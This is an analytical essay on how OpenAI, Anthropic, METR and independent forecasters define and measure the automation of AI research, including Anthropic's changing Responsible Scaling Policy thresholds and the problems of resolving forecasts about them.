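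OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using a list of AI research tasks from Epoch AI. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure, and by August the agents were doing much more technical support and experiment monitoring. High-level planning remained a tiny share. That share may be a little misleading, because OpenAI measured it in tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce, and a good plan can fit on one page while the code to carry it out fills hundreds. The September definition leaves planning to people, so planning's small share matters more for the 2028 goal.

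### Met, or redefined?

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. It said the numbers were probably accurate, but nobody outside the company could check them. It suggested watching instead whether better models arrive faster than before. Outsiders can observe this more easily, but release dates depend on much besides research speed. In the same post, OpenAI described a two-week pause in part of its training after a security incident. A pause like that could delay a model however good the intern was.

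FutureSearch gave a 43% chance that the announcement met a stricter milestone, which required a system described as "autonomous". It attributed most of its doubt to the definition. It also lowered its estimate slightly after considering when AI companies would have experiments that run without human steering, and when they would admit it.

The 43% is an odd forecast because OpenAI had already made its announcement and published its data. The main remaining uncertainty was how a resolver would read "autonomous". By the test in FutureSearch's own guide to question writing, that means the criteria were too loose. Quoting the figure as a 43% chance that OpenAI's system is as good as an intern would be wrong.

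The case that OpenAI met its goal starts from the ordinary meaning of "intern", someone who works under supervision on problems that other people choose. In July 2026, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. This is an employee's opinion rather than a measurement, but it does compare the model with a human intern, which the September post does not.

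Outsiders had also set a fairly low standard. In *AI for AI 1*, a 2024 Manifold market, traders bet on when an AI could do "intern-level" machine-learning engineering. The market's creator expected such an AI to avoid elementary mistakes, such as testing a model on its training data, but it did not have to invent new algorithms or make code run faster. A list like this leaves gaps, but traders could see it two years before OpenAI published its verdict, and they had a month to suggest changes.

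The case that OpenAI redefined the goal rests on the word "automated", which was in the name from the start. If a person defines the task, directs the work and usually steps in during longer jobs, it is fair to question how much has been automated. A human research intern also typically spends a whole summer on one project, so a task of a few days was already a modest standard for an "intern". Because OpenAI had committed to so little in writing, it could choose in September which of its earlier descriptions to keep.

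OpenAI probably has a system that fits the loose name "automated research intern", which it chose in October 2025, but it has not shown that the system can do a few days of research by itself. Its own figures suggest that in the first half of 2026 agents usually could not complete even a day's task without help.

### How to score March 2028

The description of the full researcher has also changed. In October 2025, Pachocki spoke of a "fully automated AI researcher" that could deliver larger research projects autonomously. Heaven wrote that it would tackle problems too large or complex for people, in fields from mathematics to policy. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki published a plan in which AI might be doing a considerable part of the research alongside OpenAI's staff by March 2028, according to 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), a Chinese report. The September post describes a researcher that "can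 work under human supervision". If AI does 40% of OpenAI's research in March 2028, with people supervising all of it, that would fit the June description well but not Pachocki's original one.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out which capabilities require extra safeguards, contains another relevant definition. As quoted in Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level*, the framework's highest level of self-improvement is a model capable of "fully automated AI R&D". That market, copied from a Metaculus question, resolves on what OpenAI reports. Announcing an automated researcher brings the company publicity, but reporting that a model has reached a dangerous level can bring restrictions, as happened in August when OpenAI saw signs that Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI could therefore conceivably announce an automated researcher without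 reporting that a model had reached the highest level of self-improvement.

A bet on Manifold offers a better model for who should resolve the question. In *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?*, two people with $1,000 at stake agreed on three judges, who will review the top 20 AI papers published in December 2026. For each paper, the judges will decide whether an AI agent was given a single high-level goal and did the rest itself, from reading the literature onwards. The market's creator has bet on "no" but will follow the judges' votes. Judges using this approach for OpenAI would need better evidence, because they can't tell from a finished paper how much people helped, and the company doesn't publish much of its most valuable research.

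Someone who wanted to score the 2028 target could write rules like these now.

| Part | A possible rule |
|---|---|
| Event | One system receives a research goal in a paragraph, chooses and runs the experiments, interprets the results and writes them up |
| Threshold | At least 10 of 20 projects match the work of a competent researcher who had three months for each |
| Deadline | The system exists inside OpenAI by March 31, 2028, even if the public cannot use it |
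| Evidence | Full records of all 20 attempts, including every human message |
| Resolver | Three outside AI researchers, named in advance, with confidential access |
| Rule for unforeseen cases | The panel votes and publishes its reasons; if OpenAI has halted the work for safety, the answer is "no" |

The numbers are only illustrative, but 20 projects would be enough to separate a weak system from a strong one. If the projects are independent, a system that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 5% chance of reaching ten successes, and one that succeeds 70% of the time has about a 98% chance. The panel should draw the projects at random from a long list that OpenAI's researchers write beforehand, so that the company can't pick the ones that suit its system. The list should include open-ended projects as well as ones with a score to improve. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do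 open-ended AI research* argued that most tests of AI research cover only narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify, and that real research involves much more.

The rules also have to specify which kinds of human involvement are allowed. OpenAI says it wants people to keep control of AI research, so a person may have to approve an expensive or risky experiment. Counting every approval as help would penalise OpenAI for sensible precautions, but exempting all approvals would let a researcher improve the plan while "approving" it. One solution is to let people answer only yes or no once a project has started, and to count anything longer as an intervention.

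OpenAI could name one member of the panel, a critic of its September claim could name another, and those two could pick the third. None of them should own shares in OpenAI or a competitor. OpenAI would have to agree to all this, since only it has the records. If it refuses, outsiders can still write a question about March 2028, but they will mostly be forecasting what OpenAI announces.

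## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

OpenAI would have suffered little more than embarrassment if it had missed its goal of building a research intern. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defined the automation of AI research to help decide when stronger precautions are needed. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy, lists capabilities that call for such precautions, including the ability to do AI research or speed it up dramatically. Anthropic rewrote this threshold three times between March 2025 and July 2026.

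| Version | In force from | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Lower level: a model can fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. Higher level: a year's growth in effective computing equals two average years of 2018–2024 |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress in capabilities runs at double the rate expected without AI's help, plausibly because of AI |
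| 3.4 | July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest extended period without much help from AI |

### An entry-level researcher, or a thousandfold increase

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) set the lower level at a model that could "fully automate" the job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. This resembles OpenAI's intern, but "fully" seems to exclude a system that needs a person to step in. The policy did not specify tasks or a success rate for this threshold. Anthropic could instead rule it out with an easier test of whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that failed this test could not replace a researcher either.

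That shortcut works only while models fail the easier test. By February 2026, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Claude models. Anthropic (2026) wrote that month that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

The higher level was a "dramatic acceleration" in effective computing, a measure that treats better methods as if they were extra chips. If a new method gets the same result from half the computing, effective computing doubles. Anthropic estimated that computing for the largest models had grown 4.2 times a year, that better algorithms were worth another 2.8 times, and that improvements made after the main training run were worth 3 times:

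4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35

Growth compounds, so two years at this rate would produce a 1,225-fold increase (35 × 35), which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. To meet the threshold, a model developer would have to achieve that increase in one year.

The target is very sensitive to the estimates behind it. Anthropic called the last factor, 3, an informal estimate. If the true figure were 2, two years of progress would be a factor of about 550, and if it were 4, about 2,200. The detailed definition also applied to the world's most capable model, whoever had built it, and did not mention the cause of the growth, so a competitor could have met it by buying an enormous number of chips, without any AI doing research.

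Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the entry-level researcher and the calculation. The threshold was now a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". The word "could" made the criterion counterfactual, since a model might meet it even if nobody used the model that way.

### Double the progress, or double the productivity

Readers of version 3.0 noticed that its wording could mean AI doubling either the rate at which models improve or the productivity of the people who improve them. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant the rate at which models improve.

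Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) illustrates the rule with an ordinary year in which computing grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective computing grows ninefold. At double that rate of progress, effective computing would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

If AI made every researcher twice as productive but the supply of chips grew no faster than before, Anthropic would reach a threshold based on productivity. But even if algorithms also improved twice as fast, they would become nine times as efficient in a year instead of three. Combined with the usual threefold growth in chip supply, that would increase effective computing 27 times, which is equal to a year and a half of ordinary progress.

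The real gain would probably be smaller, because researchers need computing to test their ideas. A common simplification is that algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computing for experiments. Doubling the work alone would then speed up progress by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4.

| Researchers' productivity | Growth in effective computing in a year | Years of ordinary progress |
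|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9 times | 1 |
| 2 times | 14 times | 1.2 |
| 4 times | 27 times | 1.5 |
| 9 times | 81 times | 2 |

On these assumptions, researchers must become nine times as productive before capabilities improve twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made a similar calculation for Anthropic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) and got a range of about four to nine times. She then raised the estimate to perhaps ten, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, and noted that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. She stressed that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

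Within months, Anthropic may have passed the threshold in one sense but not the other. It reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that the code was as good as before and no more verbose. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. If Kwa is right, Anthropic had passed the productivity version of the threshold by the summer, but in August it still said publicly that AI had not doubled the pace of its research.

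Version 3.1 also left open whether the threshold would be met if progress were steady but would have slowed without AI. Suppose a shortage of chips would have halved the rate of progress, and AI research tools brought it back to normal. Progress would then be twice as fast as expected without AI, even though models were improving no faster than in earlier years. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) excludes this case by also comparing progress with the fastest Anthropic had seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Anthropic added this comparison because the threshold is meant to capture the start of a process in which AI improves AI faster and faster. Anthropic admits in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

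All this makes it hard to forecast when Anthropic will cross its threshold. Version 3.0's wording lasted only about five weeks. A forecast made in March 2026 on the productivity reading would now look far too early, even if the forecaster was right about the technology. A question about a company's policy should therefore name the version it refers to.

### The staff survey

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate.

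METR's clearest criticism was that the lowest probability an employee could select was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each saw a 1% chance would have given the same answers as sixteen who each saw a 45% chance. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

Five of the 16 participants first chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Following up only on the alarming answers could bias a survey towards reassuring results, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. One of the five never answered the question directly. The risk report still stated that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, and METR (2026) objected that this counted a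 missing answer as a "no".

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated the wording and the small sample as minor issues. It was more worried that employees can't accurately judge how AI affects their own work, a problem it had found in experiments with software developers. METR (2026) gave a similar warning about one of METR's own surveys, in which people struggled with complex quantitative questions.

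Even a perfect survey would not have shown whether the threshold in version 3.0 had been met, because Anthropic had asked about replacing an entry-level researcher, not about the pace of progress. METR pointed out that AI might run all the experiments while people only chose the direction of research. That would fall short of full automation but could still speed up progress enormously.

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because it had other evidence, including its own tests and the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research.

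### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, directly addressed the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the one Anthropic showed METR. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate of that factor was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two.

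METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. Readers of the public report could not have known that the company was so close to its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

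METR published that review on November 5 together with a larger study. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models.

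The study's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
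| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also unsurprising |

One possible explanation for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. Another is that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anyone building an index must also judge whether a one-point gain among strong models is as much progress as a one-point gain among weak ones.

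METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, those with a clear measure of success. AP (2026) opened its report by saying, without that limit, that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Much research and office work has no clear measure of success, so AP's broader statement could be wrong even if METR's estimate is right.

### Does twice as fast cross the threshold?

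Cotra, who did not work on the study, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The estimated rate was about double, and METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

A stricter reading of the policy gives a different answer, because one of the policy's comparisons is with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra speed, models would still have improved 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. The actual rate is therefore only 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7 times the rate without AI. To meet the threshold on this reading, overall progress would need to be about 2.7 times as fast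 as before, if AI's share of the extra speed stayed at 80%.

However, the policy requires only that it be "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause of the doubling, which suggests that Anthropic did not intend such an exact subtraction. The period from March 2024 to October 2025 is an imperfect baseline. If AI was already helping researchers during that period, progress without AI would have been slower than METR's baseline, and the true ratio would be higher. METR's estimates are too uncertain to decide between these readings, and the policy doesn't specify how certain Anthropic must be.

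METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and describe in general terms what was missing. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the question.

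### Expected, but not observed

On November 10, five days after METR's study, Anthropic declared in an amendment to its stock market listing filing that it had met the threshold. It had previously said in the filing that it "may imminently meet" it. The new statement, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), cited the company's overall pace and "what we expect from future models", not anything Anthropic had already seen its current models do. A day earlier, in a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

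Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where Anthropic expects its research to go. The policy adds to the confusion because version 3.0 was about what a model could do, but since version 3.1 a company can cross the threshold through its overall pace, which several models and many people may produce together. A doubling in the rate of progress would therefore be hard to credit to Mythos 5.2 alone.

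The forward-looking wording predates November. Version 2.1 already counted growth that Anthropic had "observed or projected", and version 3.1 changed this to "observe or expect". Looking ahead makes sense for a safety policy because a doubling of a year's progress may take most of a year to confirm, and by then the company could have much stronger models and too little time to prepare. A late alarm could be far worse than a false one, which would lead Anthropic to take some unnecessary precautions.

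As a resolution criterion, though, "observe or expect" has a serious flaw, because the outcome can itself be a forecast. The policy doesn't say how likely the doubling must be, or how soon it must come. If Anthropic sees a 60% chance that progress will double within a year, readers could disagree about whether the company expects it. Anthropic will also usually expect the doubling before observing it, so the question will resolve on observed progress only if the acceleration surprises the company.

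Later events can't overturn such a resolution. If progress slows in 2027, Anthropic's expectation will have been wrong, but Anthropic will still have held it in November 2026. Similarly, someone who predicted that the first observed doubling would come in mid-2027 could lose a bet on Anthropic's threshold even if the doubling comes when they predicted.

Making the announcement in a securities filing may also have mattered. Companies can be sued for omitting known risks from these filings, which gave Anthropic a reason to declare early. A year before, with no listing planned for that month, Anthropic might have made a more hesitant statement on the same evidence.

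### What outsiders can check

The versions of the policy and the dates of its changes are public. Version 3.4 was still in force on December 2, according to Anthropic (2026). But Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and outsiders can't calculate the rate of progress from public data alone.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with its Mythos model and otherwise improved at the old pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times and made this explanation untenable. An outside forecaster would have needed scores for those unreleased models to rule it out.

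Anthropic has announced that it met the research threshold, but it is unclear whether it has any model for which its policy requires outside review. Anthropic must have an external reviewer examine any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. The November declaration was about future models, and Anthropic said that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review even when the policy does not require one.

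More information may become public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they allocate their computing power. Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk teams'. But the three proposed measurements do not directly track the rate of progress. AI could do 90% of the work at Anthropic without doubling that rate if the remaining 10% or a shortage of computing power limited progress.

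An easier question to resolve would be whether METR's next study will estimate that the same index is growing at least twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. This replaces Anthropic's expectation with a number published by an outside body. The question would still need a rule for cases where Anthropic changes the index or doesn't invite METR back.

### The thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

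The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has two levels for AI that improves AI. A model reaches the "high" level if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. This is close to the productivity reading that Anthropic rejected. The "critical" level requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a fivefold speed-up over 2024 in producing a generation of model improvement, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is only a twofold speed-up, so a model could cross it while still well below OpenAI's critical level.

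The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework separates acceleration from automation. A model reaches the acceleration level once developers have used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and the automation level if it can fully replace, at a similar cost, any Google team working on AI. In November 2025, DeepMind reported that its Gemini 3 Pro model had reached neither level, but that finding is a year old and is weak evidence about newer models. "Substantially" is vaguer than Anthropic's factor of two, but DeepMind's acceleration level requires a speedup that has already happened, so an expectation like the one Anthropic announced in November would not be enough to reach it.

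## Forecasters' definitions of full AI research automation

OpenAI and Anthropic each set a milestone for automating research and later announced that they had reached it. Forecasting when AI can do all of AI research requires a definition that applies to any company, regardless of what it announces. To define this, some forecasters imagine a company without its researchers, some measure how fast or skilled a company's AI is, and others count the tasks the AI can do.

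### Dismissing the researchers

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra gave a 10% chance of full or nearly full automation of AI research by the end of the year. Her test, published on the blog Planned Obsolescence, is whether the leading AI company on December 31 could fire all its technical staff and have its technical progress on relevant benchmarks slow by less than 25%. Cotra called that figure "pretty arbitrary", and thought that firing the staff in January would have more or less stopped progress.

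In August, Cotra used a milestone she calls "parity" in Planned Obsolescence (2026). The leading company reaches parity when it would be better off firing all its technical staff than getting rid of its AI agents. She expects the two milestones to come at similar times and thinks her forecasts are too noisy to separate them.

A company can still meet one definition without meeting the other. Suppose a company makes 100 units of progress a year and would make 50 without its agents. It reaches parity once the agents could make more than 50 without the people, but it passes the January test only once they could make more than 75. The January test is harder whenever AI speeds up a company's progress by more than a third, because people alone would then make less than 75. AI has probably sped up leading companies by more than that, judging by METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly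 doubled, mostly because of AI.

A company would save salaries by firing its staff, and free computing power for experiments by giving up its agents. Cotra's definition leaves open whether such savings count towards being "better off", so parity may also depend on more than progress.

Both tests specify a clear comparison, but nobody can make it. No company will dismiss its researchers to settle a forecast, and even if one did, observers would see only its progress without the researchers and would have to estimate its progress with them. The answer also depends on how long one waits, which neither test specifies. Training runs already under way might keep benchmark scores rising for a few weeks, but after a year the company would suffer if its agents were bad at choosing what to study.

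Outages and holidays could provide some evidence. If a company's agents go down for a week, its managers can see how much work people finish without them. Over a holiday, managers can see what the agents finish while most people are away. But a week is too short to show whether agents would choose good research directions.

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, suggest other signs to watch. They report on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The signs include:

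- how often people review the agents' work or intervene in it
- for what share of improvements an AI would deserve to be first author
- how a company divides its computing between experiments designed by people and by AI
- whether it stops hiring junior engineers while still hiring scientists.

How often people intervene is probably the sign closest to Cotra's January test, because agents that rarely need help are more likely to manage without people. Hiring may lag too far behind, since a company could stop relying on its researchers well before it lets them go. Spending is a poor guide to parity, because a company might pay more for agents than for salaries and still be unable to work without its people.

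Outsiders can see few of these signs. Toner and colleagues found that public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", which may also publish selectively to attract investors. California's transparency law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI did little to change this. OpenAI's usage figures and METR's study of Anthropic have since added a good deal of evidence, but both companies took part voluntarily.

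More data might not settle the argument either. The workshop found that people who expect fast progress and people who expect a plateau could each explain away contrary evidence. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those expecting a plateau could see a limit to the models' intelligence, while those expecting fast progress could blame the software around them. This seriously complicates the choice of a resolver, because two experts with the same access could still give different estimates of what a company would lose without its staff.

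### Skill, speed and cost

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, specifies what the AI itself must be able to do. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) set out the original milestones, and the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) revised them eight months later.

| Milestone | April 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coder | *Superhuman coder*: on 5% of its computing, the company can run 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, each doing the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as its best coder | *Automated coder*: on 5% of the computing, AI alone gets as much coding done as the human coders would without AI |
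| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the best researcher's whole job 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many agents | On 1% of the computing, has research taste as good as a staff made up entirely of researchers as skilled as the best one; also qualifies as an automated coder |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the best researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median, with the same speed and number of agents | The same idea, with the gap measured in standard deviations |

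"Research taste" means skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. To meet the original coding milestone, a company with 200 researchers had to be able to run 6,000 of these agents on a twentieth of its computing power. The December version has no such requirement, so a 2025 date for the superhuman coder and a 2026 date for the automated coder are not directly comparable.

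The definition of a superintelligent researcher is exact but impossible to check. If a company's best researcher is one in 160, or about 2.5 standard deviations above the median, the AI must be 7.5 standard deviations above the median. Only about one person in 31 trillion would be that skilled. To give the number a meaning, the group imagines drawing from an unlimited supply of researchers, for example from parallel Earths.

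AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the automated coder more simply than the group had before, as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition applies Cotra's idea of parity to coding alone.

The automated coder is an easier milestone than the group's description of it as "full automation of coding" suggests. Kokotajlo expects AI to have made human coders about 20 times as productive by the time it arrives. Agents that only matched coders working without AI would then produce a twentieth of what people and agents produce together. A company could therefore have an automated coder and still lose up to 95% of its coding capacity by dismissing its coders. Under Cotra's January test, it could lose no more than a quarter of its progress.

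### From faster coding to faster research

Kokotajlo and Lifland also define a progress multiplier, which compares a leading company with an imaginary version of itself that can't use AI to improve its algorithms. If the version without AI would need five weeks to match one week of the real company's progress, the multiplier is 5. Neither version may add much computing power, so the multiplier covers only better software, whereas Anthropic's threshold also includes growth in computing power. They estimated a multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder, 25 for the superhuman researcher and 250 for the superintelligent researcher.

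The multiplier is usually much smaller than the speed-up on individual tasks. Suppose AI makes 80% of research time 20 times as fast and leaves the other 20% unchanged. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 20 + 80 ÷ 20 = 24 hours, so the whole speeds up by 100 ÷ 24, or about 4.2 times. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the time by a factor of *s*, the overall speed-up is

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

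Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of time AI speeds up | Speed-up on that share | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 80% | 20 times | 4.2 times |
| 80% | No limit | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 10.3 times |

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only five times as fast. In this simple model, research would speed up by the same amount if coding took up about 81% of research time.

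*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* used the same reasoning to question the larger multipliers. For research to go 25 times as fast, work that AI does not speed up can take at most 4% of the original time. For it to go 250 times as fast, the limit is 0.4%. AI research includes many activities, such as cleaning data, designing tests and managing training runs, so a few that are hard to speed up could take that much time by themselves.

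The formula leaves out the quality of the work. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that an AI with excellent research taste could more than double progress without speeding up coding, because people would waste less time on bad experiments. The critic replied that progress is not simply the product of two such factors, since research has many parts and better choices can't make up for every bottleneck.

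In the comments on the essay, the critic conceded that the objection rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. One commenter had said that a superhuman AI researcher would have to be better than people at basically everything except vision, and the critic "would never have guessed that was the intended interpretation". The commenter then softened the claim, and Lifland said more narrowly that the definition covers whatever researchers and engineers currently do inside AI companies to improve AI's research abilities. The milestone's definition specified the number of agents, their speed and their share of the computing power, but careful readers could still disagree about which activities it included.

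### Asking people how much faster they are

In spring 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, both more than a year earlier than their previous forecasts. The AI Futures Project's next update moved its forecasts slightly earlier again, and a third team member gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. These dates are only for automating coding. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave a median of about early 2031 for "full automation of AI R&D", but later moved towards slightly longer timelines.

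The group now forecasts what will happen if AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, a late arrival won't count against the forecasters. But someone will have to judge how much of any delay was deliberate.

The group's favourite method starts from how much AI speeds up coding today. Kokotajlo estimated that speed-up at 2 times, assumed that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and treated a speed-up of 20 times as the level of an automated coder. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. The result is sensitive to the estimate of today's speed-up.

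| Speed-up of coding today | Source of the figure | Months until it reaches 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | Top of the range in a METR study | 33 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 |
| 4 times | Survey of Anthropic's staff, April 2026 | 13 |

METR believed its range of 1.04 to 1.2 was too low, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The answers from Anthropic's staff are probably too high. In an earlier randomised trial, METR gave experienced open-source developers tasks with and without AI tools from early 2025. The tasks took longer with AI, as AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) notes, and the developers systematically overestimated how much the tools helped. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown is out of date, but people may still have difficulty judging their own speed.

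Forecasters can make the same mistake. The AI Futures Project has lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, so its estimate for the end of that year was about the same as its original estimate for the beginning. Toner and colleagues warned that researchers' impressions can mislead, but still rated them among the most valuable indicators because researchers are the ones who can see which parts of the work still need a person.

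Reported speed-ups at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months. Kokotajlo argued that even if staff exaggerated, the growth must still have been fast unless they were exaggerating more and more. However, this works only if they exaggerated the gain by a constant factor. If they instead overstated their total speed by 25% both times, the true figures would be 1 and 3.2, so there would have been no gain at the start and no doubling time to extrapolate. The surveys also differed, since the earlier figure was a median for people chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one was a geometric mean.

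A reader of the group's update raised the more basic objection that no speed-up, however large, shows that AI can work without the coders. AI that makes people 20 times as fast might produce nothing on its own. I agree, and I think the group would need direct evidence of unaided work, such as how often agents finish long projects without help, before treating a 20-fold speed-up as an automated coder.

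### Counting tasks

Economists often study automation by breaking jobs into tasks. Their standard source in the United States is O\*NET, a database covering about 1,000 jobs, but its entries are too broad for tracking AI research. The first task it lists for computer and information research scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything they do.

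Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed a more detailed list of over sixty tasks, grouped into six stages of research: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The "run" stage, for example, includes watching training runs for problems, keeping large chip clusters healthy, and keeping public services stable. Epoch AI rated how far current AI automates each task.

| Rating | What AI does |
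|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, without changing how people work |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly drives |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, with a person supervising |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Repeating the ratings would show how the share of listed tasks that AI has automated changes over time. Companies could also ask their researchers how much AI speeds up each task, or sort records of AI use by task, as OpenAI did for its September report on its research intern. The list would also make a rise in a benchmark score easier to interpret, because readers could see which tasks the benchmark covers.

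Epoch AI called its ratings "quite subjective". Turning them into a date for full automation also requires deciding whether a task counts as automated at level 4 or only at level 5, and whether every task matters equally. The share of tasks automated depends on how finely the list divides the work. If AI has automated 54 of 60 tasks, the share is 90%. If an editor then splits each of the remaining six tasks into three, the share falls to 75% with no change in the AI.

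Epoch AI split tasks whose parts would probably be automated at very different times. This is sensible for tracking progress, but an editor who learns more about what is hard for AI may split tasks further in the areas where AI is weakest, making the list longer there.

The work itself may also change. AI systems might never need to write memos summarising their results if they have better ways to inform each other, so a human task could stay "unautomated" without slowing research. Conversely, some people at the CSET workshop expected researchers to keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. AI could then automate every task on a fixed list while the laboratory's researchers had as much work as before.

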